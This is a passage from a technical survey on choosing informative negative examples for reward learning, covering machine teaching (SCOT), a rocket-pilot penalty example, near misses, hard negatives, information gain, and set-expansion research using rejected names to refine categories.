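2. List the half-spaces that the rejected actions impose.
3. Remove the redundant ones. For each half-space, a linear program checks whether any weights could violate it while satisfying all the others. If none could, the half-space goes.
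4. Generate candidate demonstrations from each starting state and work out which of the remaining half-spaces each one supplies.
5. Repeatedly pick the demonstration that supplies the most half-spaces still missing, until none are.

Brown and Niekum tested SCOT on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action in a single state. They compared it with random selection and with an older method that picks demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume of possible weights:

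| Method | Demonstrated actions | States where the learner then acts wrongly | Seconds to select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the volume (10 million samples) | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random selection | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 |

SCOT resulted in roughly one-fifteenth as many errors as random selection with about the same number of demonstrations. Keeping the redundant half-spaces almost quadrupled the number of demonstrations with practically no improvement. The older method stopped too early, partly because volumes are hard to estimate in many dimensions.

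SCOT selects demonstrations rather than negative examples, but the rejected actions in each demonstration provide the information about the reward. It assumes that the teacher knows the reward and never makes a mistake. It stops as soon as the learner would behave correctly in the given environment, so a wrong-way penalty of 4.5 would be enough.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) address this last limitation in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to determine the reward if the possible trajectories there never differ along some direction that matters in other environments. Their extension of SCOT first picks environments, then picks feedback within them. They tested it on two families of 50 grid worlds, holding out ten worlds from each. In the held-out worlds, the learned rewards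 produced zero or nearly zero regret, while rewards learned from the same amount of feedback drawn uniformly across environments produced substantially more.

### The rocket

Armstrong's test case is a rocket that must travel 36 squares to a space station, starting and finishing at rest. Each turn carries a penalty of 1, with no discounting, and the pilot can change speed by up to 3 squares per turn. A change of 2 makes the passengers uncomfortable and adds a penalty of 10. A change of 3 kills some of them and adds a penalty of 1,000. The learner is given the penalty for each turn but not the other two.

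The demonstrator speeds up by 1 for six turns and slows down by 1 for six turns, which covers exactly 36 squares in 12 turns. The learner can work out faster plans that use bursts, meaning changes of 2 or 3. The demonstrator rejected all of them, so each gives a lower bound on a penalty:

| Rejected plan | Turns saved | Bursts | Penalty per burst is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 turns | 1 | 2 of size 2 | 1/2 |
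| 10 turns | 2 | 3 of size 2 | 2/3 |
| 9 turns | 3 | 5 of size 2 | 3/5 |
| 9 turns | 3 | 8 of size 2 | 3/8 |
| 9 turns | 3 | 2 of size 3 | 3/2 |

The 10-turn plan, for example, has a total of 10 plus three penalties. That total can't be lower than the demonstrated plan's 12, so each penalty is at least 2/3. This bound makes the other three plans with bursts of size 2 redundant. But the true penalty is 10, fifteen times the bound. For bursts of size 3, the demonstration implies a penalty of at least 1.5, while the true penalty is 1,000.

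Longer trips wouldn't help much. In the first *Goal completion* post, Armstrong shows that a pilot can replace any change of 2 with two changes of 1, adding at most one turn. A burst of size 2 therefore never saves more than one turn on a trip that starts and ends at rest, so no such trip can show that its penalty is above 1. By the same reasoning, no such trip can show that the penalty for a burst of size 3 is above 2.

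A different starting state is more informative. Suppose the rocket is two squares from the station and approaching at speed 2. A braking burst of size 2 docks it in one turn. A pilot who brakes gently overshoots and has to come back, which takes four turns. A pilot who accepts the three extra turns shows that the penalty for a burst of size 2 is at least 3.

A commenter on the post proposed that the learner report bounds like these to people. It could tell them that there seems to be an unstated penalty of at least a certain size, and ask whether the penalty is real or "just a lack of creativity on the part of the experts".

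#### Adding a warning

Suppose somebody warns the learner against the 9-turn plan with two bursts of size 3. If the learner takes this to mean only that the plan is worse than the demonstration, it gets the bound of 3/2 again and learns nothing new.

Armstrong's criterion lets it infer more. The person warned against this plan and not against the 10-turn plan with three bursts of size 2, which a hurried pilot might also try. The plan in the warning is therefore presumably the more costly one. Writing p₂ and p₃ for the two penalties, this means

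9 + 2p₃ > 10 + 3p₂

so p₃ is more than 1.5 times p₂. The learner now knows which kind of burst is worse. If it also knows that p₂ is 10, it can conclude that p₃ is above 15.5, which is a clear improvement on 1.5 but nowhere near 1,000. The rest has to come from elsewhere. Armstrong suggests that actuaries may already have worked out the trade-off between injury and death, and that people could give the learner this ratio directly.

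Brown and Niekum tested a similar inference, in which the learner uses the teacher's choice of these demonstrations over others as evidence. It favours rewards under which the demonstrations look both optimal and informative. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, with 50 random rewards, it learned from fewer demonstrations than a learner that considered only optimality. But SCOT picked the demonstrations, so the teacher behaved just as the learner assumed, whereas someone giving offhand warnings may not.

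#### Extreme examples

*Goal completion* suggests that *extreme examples* might be at least as useful as negative ones. These are valid decisions that people make in unusual or urgent situations, such as when a rocket must rush to deliver medical supplies.

Suppose the emergency raises the cost of each turn to 100 and the learner knows this. The pilot's best choice is now the 9-turn plan with five bursts of size 2, which costs 950, compared with 1,200 for the gentle plan. Two comparisons tell the learner most of what it needs:

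- The pilot preferred this plan to the 10-turn plan with three bursts of size 2. So 900 + 5p₂ is at most 1,000 + 3p₂, and p₂ is at most 50.
- The pilot could have arrived in eight turns with two bursts of size 3 and three of size 2, but didn't. So 900 + 5p₂ is at most 800 + 2p₃ + 3p₂, and p₃ is at least 50 + p₂.

One urgent trip is enough to put an upper limit on the penalty for discomfort and to show that the penalty for deaths is considerably larger. Ordinary trips from rest could do neither, however many were observed, because the pilot never uses a burst on them.

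Setting an upper limit on p₃ would require a demonstration in which the pilot chose to kill passengers. With the true penalties, that choice is worthwhile only when the penalty for a turn exceeds 1,980. Nobody would stage such a demonstration, so the learner would have to rely on imagined cases or on a number someone supplies.

#### When the learner is missing a feature

So far, the learner has had a feature for bursts. The problem is harder when that feature is missing. The pilot takes 12 turns where nine would be enough, and no sensible weights on the learner's existing features can explain this, so the learner has to propose a new feature.

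Armstrong proposes choosing from a short list the feature that best separates the demonstrator's actions from two other groups: the actions in the learner's own plan and any negative examples. The list must be short because a feature that simply recorded every difference would separate them perfectly and mean nothing elsewhere. Even so, the learner might pick "speeding up by 2" when the right feature is "changing speed by 2 in either direction". Its next plan would then speed up gently and brake hard, arriving in 11 turns, and it would need another round to add a feature for hard braking. (Armstrong also proposes checking whether the negative examples speed up this process at all.)

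### Near misses

The best negative example for finding out which feature matters may be one that differs from a positive example in a single respect. In *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), Winston developed a program that learned concepts this way. He explains the method with toy blocks in *Lecture 15* of a 2010 MIT course.

The teacher first shows the program an arch: two upright blocks with a third lying across them. The program describes it as a network of parts and relations, such as "supports". The teacher then shows the same blocks with no support relations and says this isn't an arch. Only one kind of relation has changed, so the program concludes that the uprights *must* support the top. Next the teacher pushes the uprights together under the top and again says this isn't an arch. The program concludes that the uprights must not touch.

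Winston calls each of these non-arches a *near miss*. Near misses always narrow the concept, while further positive examples, such as an arch with a red top, broaden it. The program learns something definite from every example, but only because its descriptions leave out irrelevant details such as surface blemishes. If a non-arch differed in five ways, the program couldn't determine which of them disqualified it.

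On the drive home, a near miss would be a trip identical to the main road except that one block of it runs against the traffic. The difference in features is (0, 0, −1), so only the wrong-way driving can explain why the driver rejected this trip. But the rejection implies only that the penalty for wrong-way driving is at least zero, because the trip has no advantage that the driver gave up. A near miss is therefore useful for finding out whether a feature matters, but not how much. The one-way street also differs by four minutes, so rejecting it shows that the penalty is at least as large as the value of the time saved.

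Winston adds that a teacher has to know what the student already knows, because the most useful mistakes to explain are those just beyond the student's present knowledge. The teacher can give a reminder when a mistake depends on an old lesson, but has to postpone explaining mistakes that depend on much later material.

This may explain why Lee and colleagues, in a study with 216 people, got mixed results from demonstrations chosen to contradict what the viewer probably expected. Compared with demonstrations chosen by the usual single-action comparisons, the surprising ones raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered scores on easy tests from 90% to 83%, and viewers found that they took more effort. Both kinds narrowed the possible weights equally by the end, so they would rank the same under the geometric criterion. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few surprises were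 too far from what people expected.

### Hard negatives

A program that trains on millions of examples has to select informative negatives by a criterion it can compute without a teacher. It usually selects *hard negatives*, which are negative examples that the current model scores almost as highly as positive ones.

Hard negatives help because of how training works. Suppose the learner compares the chosen trip with one rejected trip and maximises the log-probability of choosing correctly under softmax with β = 1. If the chosen trip currently scores higher by g, each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a strength of

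1 / (1 + exp(g))

For the learner with a wrong-way penalty of 4.5, the one-way street is half a point behind the main road, so the push is 0.38. For an absurd trip that is 48 points behind, the push is about 10⁻²¹. If trips were chosen at random, the learner would spend nearly all its time on comparisons that have almost no effect.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum margin planning both search for hard negatives, though neither paper uses the term. They repeat the search after each update because a negative stops being hard once the learned reward ranks it below the demonstrations.

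This criterion is weak because it uses only the model's score, not how good the action actually is. A disastrous action that the model overrates is a hard negative, but so is an alternative that really is nearly as good as the chosen action. The cut through the supermarket car park is the worst case. Nothing is wrong with this route, yet it is the hardest negative available, because a learner with the correct weights scores it at −10, two points above the main road.

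Armstrong's criterion adds the missing requirement that the action be disproportionately harmful, which excludes the car park. Its "likely" means roughly the same as "hard" when the learner is the one likely to choose the action. But applying the criterion requires someone to judge how harmful an action is.

### Expected information gain

A more general approach is to calculate, before asking a question, how much the answer would reduce the learner's uncertainty. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. The *expected information gain* of a question is the current entropy of that distribution minus its average entropy after the answer.

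Suppose the learner thinks the wrong-way penalty is either 4.5 or 50, with equal probability, so it has one bit of uncertainty. Watching the driver choose between the main road and the one-way street has an expected gain of 0.22 bits, because the driver takes the one-way street 38% of the time if the penalty is 4.5 and practically never if it is 50. Watching a choice between the main road and the side street gains nothing, because the split is 73 to 27 under either penalty.

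The second choice shows why uncertainty about what the driver will do is the wrong thing to measure. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier method fails for this reason, because it requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Their test grid had a "jail" cell that nobody can leave, where no action makes a difference and the expert picks at random. The method requested a demonstration in the jail every time and never learned anything useful. Two methods based on information gain learned the optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs. A learner that trains on hard negatives without checking for near-ties can fail in the same way.

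Information gain also explains why extreme examples are useful. If the penalty is either 20 or 5,000, an ordinary choice between the main road and the one-way street yields less than a ten-millionth of a bit. If the one-way street would save 100 minutes, the driver will certainly take it if the penalty is 20 and certainly not if it is 5,000, so a single observation reveals which penalty is correct.

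The value of resolving uncertainty about a reward depends on what the reward will be used for. Bajgar and colleagues therefore define two kinds of information gain, one about the reward itself and one about *regret*. The second measures how much is learned, for each state and action, about whether the learner's current choice is correct, approximately correct or wrong. For example, a learner that already avoids lava gains no information about regret by finding out exactly how bad lava is.

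The distinction between the regret and reward criteria mattered in some tests. In a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting points, much of the grid was irrelevant to good behaviour. A version of the regret criterion that gave more weight to states the learner would often visit reached zero regret by the 50th query, and the reward criterion did worse. In an 8-by-8 grid where the learner might start anywhere, the two performed about equally well.

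In an older alternative, *value at risk*, the learner requests a demonstration in the state where it might plausibly lose the most. This could be measured by the 95th percentile of the loss, given everything the learner still considers possible. The method resembles Armstrong's criterion, and it avoids the nuclear war problem because, with that cutoff, it ignores any possibility less than 5% likely, however terrible. In Brown and Niekum's comparison on 100 random grids, value at risk came close to the benchmark set by SCOT, even though SCOT was given the true reward. Requesting demonstrations in states where the expert's action was most uncertain ended up no better than choosing states at random.

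These calculations take a lot of computation, and until recently researchers mostly ran them in small grids. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied reward information gain and value at risk to Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with continuous states, and both substantially outperformed random queries. Villin and colleagues use information gain to choose whole environments. Their analysis suggests that a learned reward transfers worst to the environment with the most information left to gain, so that environment is the best one to ask about next.

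### Which criterion for which purpose

The table below compares how the criteria rate the same trips, which makes their disagreements easier to see. It uses the learner that estimates the wrong-way penalty at 4.5 when the true value is 50. Two of the trips are invented: the near miss described earlier and a shortcut against the traffic that would get the driver home in one minute. The information gain is again for deciding between penalties of 4.5 and 50.

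| Rejected trip | Learner's chance of preferring it to the main road | True loss | Chance × loss | Wrong-way penalty it implies | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | 27% | 1 | 0.27 | No bound | 0 |
| Near miss (12 minutes) | 1% | 50 | 0.55 | At least 0 | 0.006 |
| One-way street (8 minutes) | 38% | 46 | 17 | At least 4 | 0.22 |
| Wrong-way shortcut (1 minute) | 99.8% | 39 | 39 | At least 11 | 0.99 |

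The shortcut ranks first in every column except true loss, where the near miss ranks first because it has no saving to offset the penalty. The learner would almost certainly take the shortcut, but the driver would refuse it. Such a trip may not exist on the real roads, which is one reason to generate negative examples rather than only look for them in recordings.

Hardness is a misleading criterion for the side street. By the first column, the side street is a far better negative example than the near miss, but it provides no information about wrong-way driving and is nearly as good as the main road. Hard negatives suit large training sets where nobody can estimate the true loss, provided that another method removes the near-ties.

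The near miss does badly on almost every measure because the table is for a learner that already has a feature for wrong-way driving. For a learner without that feature, the near miss may be the most useful of the four, since the other wrong-way trips also differ in length and the learner could attribute their rejection to length instead.

To learn the reward itself, for use on other roads or in emergencies, one should choose rejected actions that give tight half-spaces or information about the reward. Both criteria favour actions with large compensating advantages. If the goal is good driving on familiar roads, choosing actions that give information about regret or value at risk wastes fewer questions. Armstrong's criterion is most useful for interpreting examples that people volunteer, because people already consider likelihood and harm when choosing them.

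Larian and colleagues provide some evidence that such examples are useful. In grid worlds with lava, they compared learning from rankings of random trajectory pairs with learning from emergency stops, where a person halts the robot partway through a trajectory. In theory, rankings narrow down the reward further given unlimited data, because they can compare any two trajectories, including two bad ones. But with limited data sampled at random, stops led to lower regret. The stops clustered at moments when the robot was about to enter the lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. The people in this experiment were simulated and made no mistakes.

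## Set expansion: negative examples in a simpler problem

Most of the experiments on choosing informative negatives used small grids and simulated teachers. Researchers can test similar ideas on real text in set expansion, where a program completes a category from a few of its members. They can do this because they can check the program's answer against a complete list, such as Wikipedia's list of Texas counties.

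### Expanding seeds by similarity

Most of these programs rely on words with similar meanings appearing in similar contexts. They record which words occur near each name in a large collection of text. *Information Extraction for Clinical Narratives* (Jindal, 2013) lists some that occur near "Pete Sampras" in news stories, including "champion", "seeded" and "Wimbledon". The programs then represent each name as a vector with one number per nearby word. The number is high if the word occurs near that name more often than chance would predict.

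The standard method then takes three steps:

1. Average the vectors of the seeds. The result is the *centroid*, μ.
2. Compare every other name x with the centroid, using the cosine similarity cos(x, μ) = Σ xᵢμᵢ / (|x| |μ|). This is 1 if x and μ have the same contexts in the same proportions, and 0 if they have none in common.
3. Output the names with the highest similarity.

The centroid goes wrong when a seed has two meanings. Vyas and Pantel (2009), in *Semi-Automatic Entity Set Refinement*, show what happened when they gave Google Sets, a set-expansion service that Google has since closed, the Roman gods Minerva, Neptune, Bacchus, Juno and Apollo. The suggestions included Mars, Venus, Mercury and Jupiter, but also Moon, asteroid, Earth, comet and Sun. Neptune is a planet as well as a god, so contexts like "orbit" had probably got into the centroid and brought other celestial bodies with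 them. Errors like these are systematic, because one ambiguous seed produces a whole family of them. (The list also contained "Sonne", which Vyas and Pantel put down to the word being too rare for reliable statistics.)

The problem gets worse if the program works in rounds and treats its best guesses as new seeds. *A Probabilistic Co-Bootstrapping Method for Entity Set Expansion* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that is supposed to find capitals, starting from Rome, Beijing and Paris. Rome matches the pattern "* is the city of", which also matches Milan and Chicago. Those cities supply more city patterns, and after a few rounds the program is collecting cities in general, an error called *semantic drift*. When Shi and colleagues ran a version with only positive seeds, just five of its top 20 results were capitals. The others included Tampa, Omaha and Chattanooga.

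### Two ways to use an error

Suppose an editor looks at the list of Roman gods and marks "Earth" as wrong. Deleting Earth fixes only that error, so Vyas and Pantel tried two ways to make the program find related errors too.

Their *similarity method* removes every name that resembles the error. Their *feature modification method* instead removes from the centroid every context it shares with the error. The program then compares all the names with the edited centroid and drops those that no longer resemble it.

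A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose there are only four contexts, and the centroid of the seeds is (3, 3, 1, 1):

| Name | temple | worship | planet | orbit | Similarity to centroid | Similarity to Earth | Similarity to edited centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Earth | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Comet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0 |

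The similarity method removes comet because it is similar to Earth, but it also removes Mars for the same reason. The feature modification method removes "planet" and "orbit" from the centroid, which becomes (3, 3, 0, 0). Earth and comet then share no features with the centroid, while Mars still shares the features for temples and worshippers and stays on the list.

The second method is also cheap to run, because the program can update each old similarity without going back to the full vectors:

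cos(x, μ′) = cos(x, μ) × (Σ xᵢμ′ᵢ / Σ xᵢμᵢ) × (|μ| / |μ′|)

Here μ′ is the edited centroid. For Mars this gives 0.79 × 12/18 × 4.47/4.24, or 0.55 as in the table.

Vyas and Pantel note that Mars is unusual. When two names share one meaning, their other meanings are seldom similar. Apple and Sun have both been names of computer companies, for instance, but a fruit isn't much like a star. The similarity method should therefore do less damage to most lists than to the list of Roman gods.

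The experiments tested both methods on 50 Wikipedia lists, including classical pianists, cocktails and Archbishops of Canterbury, with an average of 208 members. A program took the place of human editors. It went down each expanded list and marked the first name that wasn't on the Wikipedia list, then repeated this after each correction. The measure was *R-precision*, which for a true list of 20 members is the share of the top 20 names in the expanded list that are correct.

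| Errors marked | Delete only the error | Similarity method | Feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.234 | 0.220 |
| 5 | 0.235 | 0.266 | 0.267 |
| 10 | 0.243 | 0.286 | 0.322 |

Vyas and Pantel report that R-precision improves by 26% with five marked errors and by 51% with ten. Those figures fit the feature modification method if R-precision started at about 0.21. Some of the improvement with ten errors would come from simply deleting them. Compared with deletion alone, the feature modification method was 33% better after ten errors and the similarity method was 18% better. Even in the best result, about two-thirds of the top names were still wrong.

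The similarity method was ahead for the first four errors because it removes names immediately. Editing the centroid lowers the scores of bad names from the start, but it took four or five errors to push many of them below the cut-off. The similarity method then ran out of useful errors. Once an editor has dealt with the celestial bodies, the remaining mistakes tend to be isolated ones like "Sonne", and marking one doesn't help the program find others.

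### When the error shares the right features

Deleting shared contexts works for Roman gods because "orbit" has nothing to do with being a god. In narrower categories, the wrong answers often share contexts that help identify the right ones. *Fine-grained Entity Set Refinement with User Feedback* (Min and Grishman, 2011) gives the example of New York appearing in a list of national capitals. News stories often connect New York with the words "capital" and "president" because it is a financial capital and politically important. If an editor marks New York as an error, the feature modification method deletes these contexts, which are some of the best evidence that a city is a national capital.

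Min and Grishman lower the weight of these contexts instead. Their new centroid is

μ = (average of the seeds and accepted names) − γ × (average of the rejected names)

with γ = 0.25. A context that is strong in the capitals and weaker in New York therefore loses some weight but survives. They also choose which names to show the user. For positives, they prefer names that resemble the centroid and appear in many different contexts. For negatives, they train two classifiers on different halves of the contexts and pick names on which the two disagree.

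They tested the methods on three lists with more than 200 members each, again with simulated users. These are the R-precision scores after ten rounds, averaged over 40 runs:

| Method | National capitals | IT companies | New York neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the most obvious correct name each round | 0.265 | 0.327 | 0.206 |
| Delete contexts shared with an error | 0.245 | 0.306 | 0.169 |
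| Reweight using negatives only | 0.256 | 0.314 | 0.181 |
| Add informative positives only | 0.325 | 0.445 | 0.248 |
| Use informative positives and negatives | 0.343 | 0.481 | 0.262 |

Reweighting beat deletion on all three lists, but negative examples alone did worse than adding an obvious positive example. For national capitals, deletion made the list slightly worse, from 0.253 after the second round to 0.245 after the tenth.

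The method in the last row, which combines the two kinds of example, received two labels per round while the others received one, so its scores aren't directly comparable with theirs. With eight labels each, positives alone scored higher than the combination on all three lists (0.325 to 0.316 for capitals). But the positives-only score for capitals stopped rising after eight rounds, while the combined score continued rising to 0.343. So the first few labels were better used on positives, and negatives became useful once more positives had stopped helping.

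### Methods with a place for negatives

A centroid is an average of positive examples, so it has no obvious place for a negative one. Adding Pete Sampras to the average of some female tennis players would make the program more likely to suggest men. Min and Grishman's subtraction is one solution. Jindal and Roth published two others the same year in *Learning from Negative Examples in Set-Expansion*. Jindal describes them in more detail.

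The first keeps the centroid but gives each context k a weight wₖ:

similarity(x, μ) = Σ wₖxₖμₖ / (|x| |μ|)

A linear program chooses the weights that maximise the total similarity of the positive examples to the centroid minus that of the negative examples, with every positive scoring at least 0.2 and every negative at most 0.0001. Abbeel and Ng do something similar when they look for reward weights that separate the demonstrator from other policies.

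The limit of 0.0001 is so strict that the program has to give almost no weight to any context that a negative example shares with the centroid, which is nearly the same as deleting the context.

The second method replaces the centroid with a separate ranking for each example. For each positive example, the program ranks all the names by their similarity to it and awards points by rank. If the user wants a list of M names, a name at rank r receives 10(2M − r) points, with a large bonus for first place and nothing beyond rank 2M. The program also adds the similarity itself, which is tiny by comparison. Each negative example produces a ranking in the same way, but its points count against the names.

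Suppose the user wants 100 female tennis players and has given three of them as seeds. A male player who comes 50th in all three rankings gets 4,500 points, and a female player who comes 60th in all three gets 4,200. The user then adds Pete Sampras as a negative example. The man is fifth in Sampras's ranking and loses 1,950 points, while the woman is 120th and loses 800. She now leads by 3,400 to 2,550. Any tennis player would lose points for resembling Sampras, but she gained more than she lost because she also resembles the seeds. Mars could likewise stay in the results after Earth is added as a negative example.

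Jindal tested these methods on about 656,000 news stories containing 386,000 different personal names. The scores below are *mean average precision*, which is out of 100 and is higher when correct names are nearer the top of the list. Each category had six negative examples and 12 positive ones, except Australian cricketers, which had nine positives. The plain centroid could use only the positives.

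| Category | Negative examples | Plain centroid | Weighted centroid | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female tennis players | Male tennis players | 57.9 | 70.3 | 89.6 |
| Indian politicians | Other politicians | 36.4 | 48.9 | 64.2 |
| Athletes | Footballers, skiers | 49.6 | 54.9 | 73.3 |
| Film actors | Musicians, film directors | 55.1 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| Australian cricketers | Other countries' cricketers | 59.7 | 51.6 | 72.6 |

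Negatives account for only part of the difference between the plain centroid and voting. For female tennis players, voting already scored 72.0 with 12 positives and no negatives, and adding negatives raised the score by 17.6 points. Negatives added between 7.9 and 10 points for politicians, athletes and cricketers, but only 2.8 for film actors.

Adding more positive examples did not have the same effect. Increasing the number of female players from 9 to 30 barely changed the voting score, which went from 74.7 to 74.3. This agrees with Min and Grishman's result for capitals. Another female player mostly confirms that the category is related to tennis, whereas a rejected male player shows that it also depends on sex.

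The weighted centroid did worse than the plain one on Australian cricketers. Jindal doesn't explain this, but the strict limit on negatives may be responsible. Australian and English cricketers share nearly all their contexts, so the program would have little left after discounting the shared ones.

### Finding the errors worth marking

All of this assumes that somebody can think of good negative examples. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Corpus-based Set Expansion by Auxiliary Sets Generation and Co-Expansion*, object that this requires people to predict how the program will go wrong. If the target set is female tennis players, male tennis players are an obvious negative example, but so are female footballers and female volleyball players, and the list could go on indefinitely. In specialised fields, few people would know enough to supply any examples.

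The objection is strongest against negatives that people make up before the program has run. Shi and colleagues mention a program that collects chemical elements and drifts towards colours because of silver and gold, which few chemists would have predicted. Jindal avoids some of this difficulty by having the user look at the program's list first. The user marks wrong names near the top, which are hard negatives, and correct names near the bottom, which the program almost missed. For female tennis players, this scored 88.6, while the opposite choices scored 73.4. Much of that difference probably came from the positives, since choosing them well added 11 points before the user marked any negatives.

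Shi and colleagues made a more direct comparison. In one version of their program, people supplied the negative seeds by hand, and in the other, the negative seeds were the wrong answers among the program's first ten results. Across 13 categories, 34% of the top 200 names were correct with no negatives, 57% with the handmade negatives, and 66% with the program's own errors. The handmade negatives evidently helped, but the program's errors were a more accurate guide to where it was about to drift.

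Their program uses negatives to judge which patterns it can trust. For each pattern, it calculates what share of the known names that match the pattern are positive:

| Pattern | Share of matches that are capitals |
|---|---|
| * is the capital of | 0.93 |
| at the embassy in * | 0.83 |
| * is the city of | 0.27 |
| at the hotel in * | 0.19 |

Without negative examples, every one of these shares would be 100%, and the program couldn't tell that "* is the city of" was misleading.

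After each round, the program looks for new negatives among the names that are hardest to classify. It keeps Shanghai and Milan, for example, and ignores Nokia, which is little help in learning to tell capitals from other cities. The risk is that some of these hard names may actually be capitals. Tehran, a capital, is among the 20 top negatives that Shi and colleagues list for that category.

#### Rejecting one suggestion at a time

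Vickrey, Kipersztok and Koller (2010), in *An Active Learning Approach to Finding Related Terms*, involve the user throughout. Their program suggests one word, the user says yes or no, and the program retrains before suggesting the next. Each word j has a list of features mᵢⱼ, which measure how similar it is to various other words according to two thesauruses and a large body of text. The program gives the word a score and converts it to a probability:

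zⱼ = Σ θᵢmᵢⱼ and P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−zⱼ))

It then picks the weights θ that make the user's answers so far most likely, with a penalty on large weights. The score has the same form as a linear reward, with θ in place of w. When the user rejects a word, that answer's contribution to the gradient for each weight is proportional to the probability the program had given to "yes". The program always suggests its highest-scoring word, so most rejected words are ones it rated highly, and nobody has to search for hard negatives.

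This system scored 36% higher than a strong baseline, but it also used more sources of similarity. Retraining on the user's answers raised mean average precision by 13%, from 0.286 to 0.322 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was much larger for complex groups such as luxury car brands, where the score rose from 0.207 to 0.335, than for simple groups such as car brands, where it rose from 0.344 to 0.366.

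Vickrey and colleagues attribute the second result partly to negative evidence. That makes sense, because a user who wants luxury cars can show that being a car isn't enough by rejecting an ordinary one. But the user's "yes" answers also became training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rejections.

#### Generating rival categories automatically

Huang and colleagues' own answer to their objection is to have the program produce the negatives. Given some countries, for example, it finds cities and provinces and treats them as rival categories, which they call *auxiliary sets*. It works as follows:

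1. For each seed, find closely related terms and group them. Australia might produce one group with Brisbane and Perth and another with Queensland and New South Wales. The grouping stops before a seed would join one of these groups, so that the groups stay separate from the target category.
2. Match the groups of different seeds. The program represents words as vectors in which similar relations correspond to similar differences, so that Berlin − Germany is roughly equal to Paris − France. It takes the centre of Australia's group of cities, adds Germany − Australia, and checks whether the terms near the resulting point overlap with one of Germany's groups.
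3. Merge the groups that match and discard the others. The merged groups are the auxiliary sets.
4. Expand the target and the auxiliary sets together, using the contexts that best hold each set together and keep it apart from the rest.

In step 4, the program rejects the context "Montreal, __ ," because it fits both Canada and Ontario. It keeps "the United Kingdom, __ , Australia" because that context fits countries and hardly anything else. When Huang and colleagues expanded Australia, France and Germany without auxiliary sets, the first ten results included Brussels and Paris. With auxiliary sets, all ten were countries.

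The auxiliary sets raised mean average precision over the first 50 results from 0.861 to 0.905 on 40 sets of seeds from Wikipedia, and from 0.793 to 0.830 on 15 sets from news stories. The gain over the first ten results on Wikipedia was only 0.012, presumably because drift takes time to build up.

The auxiliary sets made little difference for Chinese provinces and US states. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method hadn't found meaningful auxiliary sets for them, although the examples they print, Chinese cities and American cities, seem sensible. A more serious limitation is that the method looks for sets whose members all relate to the seeds in the same way, as cities do to countries. It probably wouldn't produce male tennis players as an auxiliary set for female ones, since no particular man corresponds to Steffi Graf as Berlin does to Germany.

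### Negative seeds as part of the definition

For very narrow categories, a few positive seeds may not be enough to specify what the user wants, however well the program works. *UltraWiki* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who enters the phone brands Motorola, Microsoft Mobile and Google. The user might want American brands or brands that use Android. Adding some brands that use iOS as negative seeds shows that the user cares about the operating system.

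Negative seeds can also express an exclusion. A user who wants phone brands from anywhere except Asia only has to give a few Asian brands as negative seeds. Without them, the user would have to list examples from every other continent and hope that the program worked out what was missing.

Li and colleagues built a large test collection for this problem. They took ten ordinary categories from Wikipedia, recorded two or three attributes for each member (such as a phone brand's operating system and the continent it comes from), and combined the attributes into more than 200 narrow categories. Each query has three to five positive seeds and as many negative ones, all from the same ordinary category. About 99% of the narrow categories overlap with another, so a program can't succeed just by recognising phone brands.

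One of their two methods uses the negative seeds only at the end. It first ranks names by their similarity to the positive seeds alone, which should bring in all the phone brands. It then moves names down the list if they share the attributes of the negative seeds. An iOS brand shares most of its contexts with an Android brand, so using it as a negative from the start could remove the brands the user wants. This is the New York problem again, and postponing the negatives is another way to avoid it.

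Li and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work, in which they think negatives only helped locate the edge of a category that the positives had already described. They mention ProbExpan, which finds hard negatives automatically and uses *contrastive learning* to move the vectors of similar items together and those of the negatives away. The distinction is reasonable for ProbExpan but doesn't fit all the earlier work, because Jindal's male tennis players helped define a narrow category in much the same way as the iOS brands.

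### From categories to rewards

For reward learning, the most useful result is that a good negative example reveals which feature is misleading the learner. "Earth" was valuable because it exposed "orbit" as a misleading feature, and the city patterns did no harm once Milan had revealed what they matched. The IRL equivalent is a trip that the learner rates highly but the driver rejects, which shows that some feature has the wrong weight or is missing.

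The results also suggest two ways not to use such a trip. Suppose the driver rejects going the wrong way down the one-way street. Penalising every similar trip would also penalise using that road in the permitted direction, just as rejecting Earth also removed Mars. Deleting the features that the rejected trip shares with good trips would be worse, because one of them is speed, which the driver does care about. Like New York among the capitals, the one-way street is tempting for mostly good reasons. The learner therefore needs to adjust the feature weights, using the demonstrations to preserve the good features.

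Set expansion is easier than reward learning, though. Each name is right or wrong by itself, whereas a trip is a sequence of decisions. If somebody rejects a trip with 20 turns, the learner has to work out which turn was wrong, and it may not be the one where the problem showed up. For example, a driver who enters a street with no legal way out made the mistake at the previous junction. Correcting a reward can also send the learner down roads it had never tried, where it may make new kinds of error, while the names in a collection of news stories stay the same whatever the program learns.

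Membership also has no degrees. Neither Earth nor a comet is a Roman god, and neither is closer to being one, so one label can cover both. The side street and the one-way street are both worse than the main road, but the driver loses 1 point on the side street and 46 on the one-way street. A learner that recorded only that neither was the right way home would miss that difference.

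## Deriving negatives from better-looking plans the demonstrator passed up

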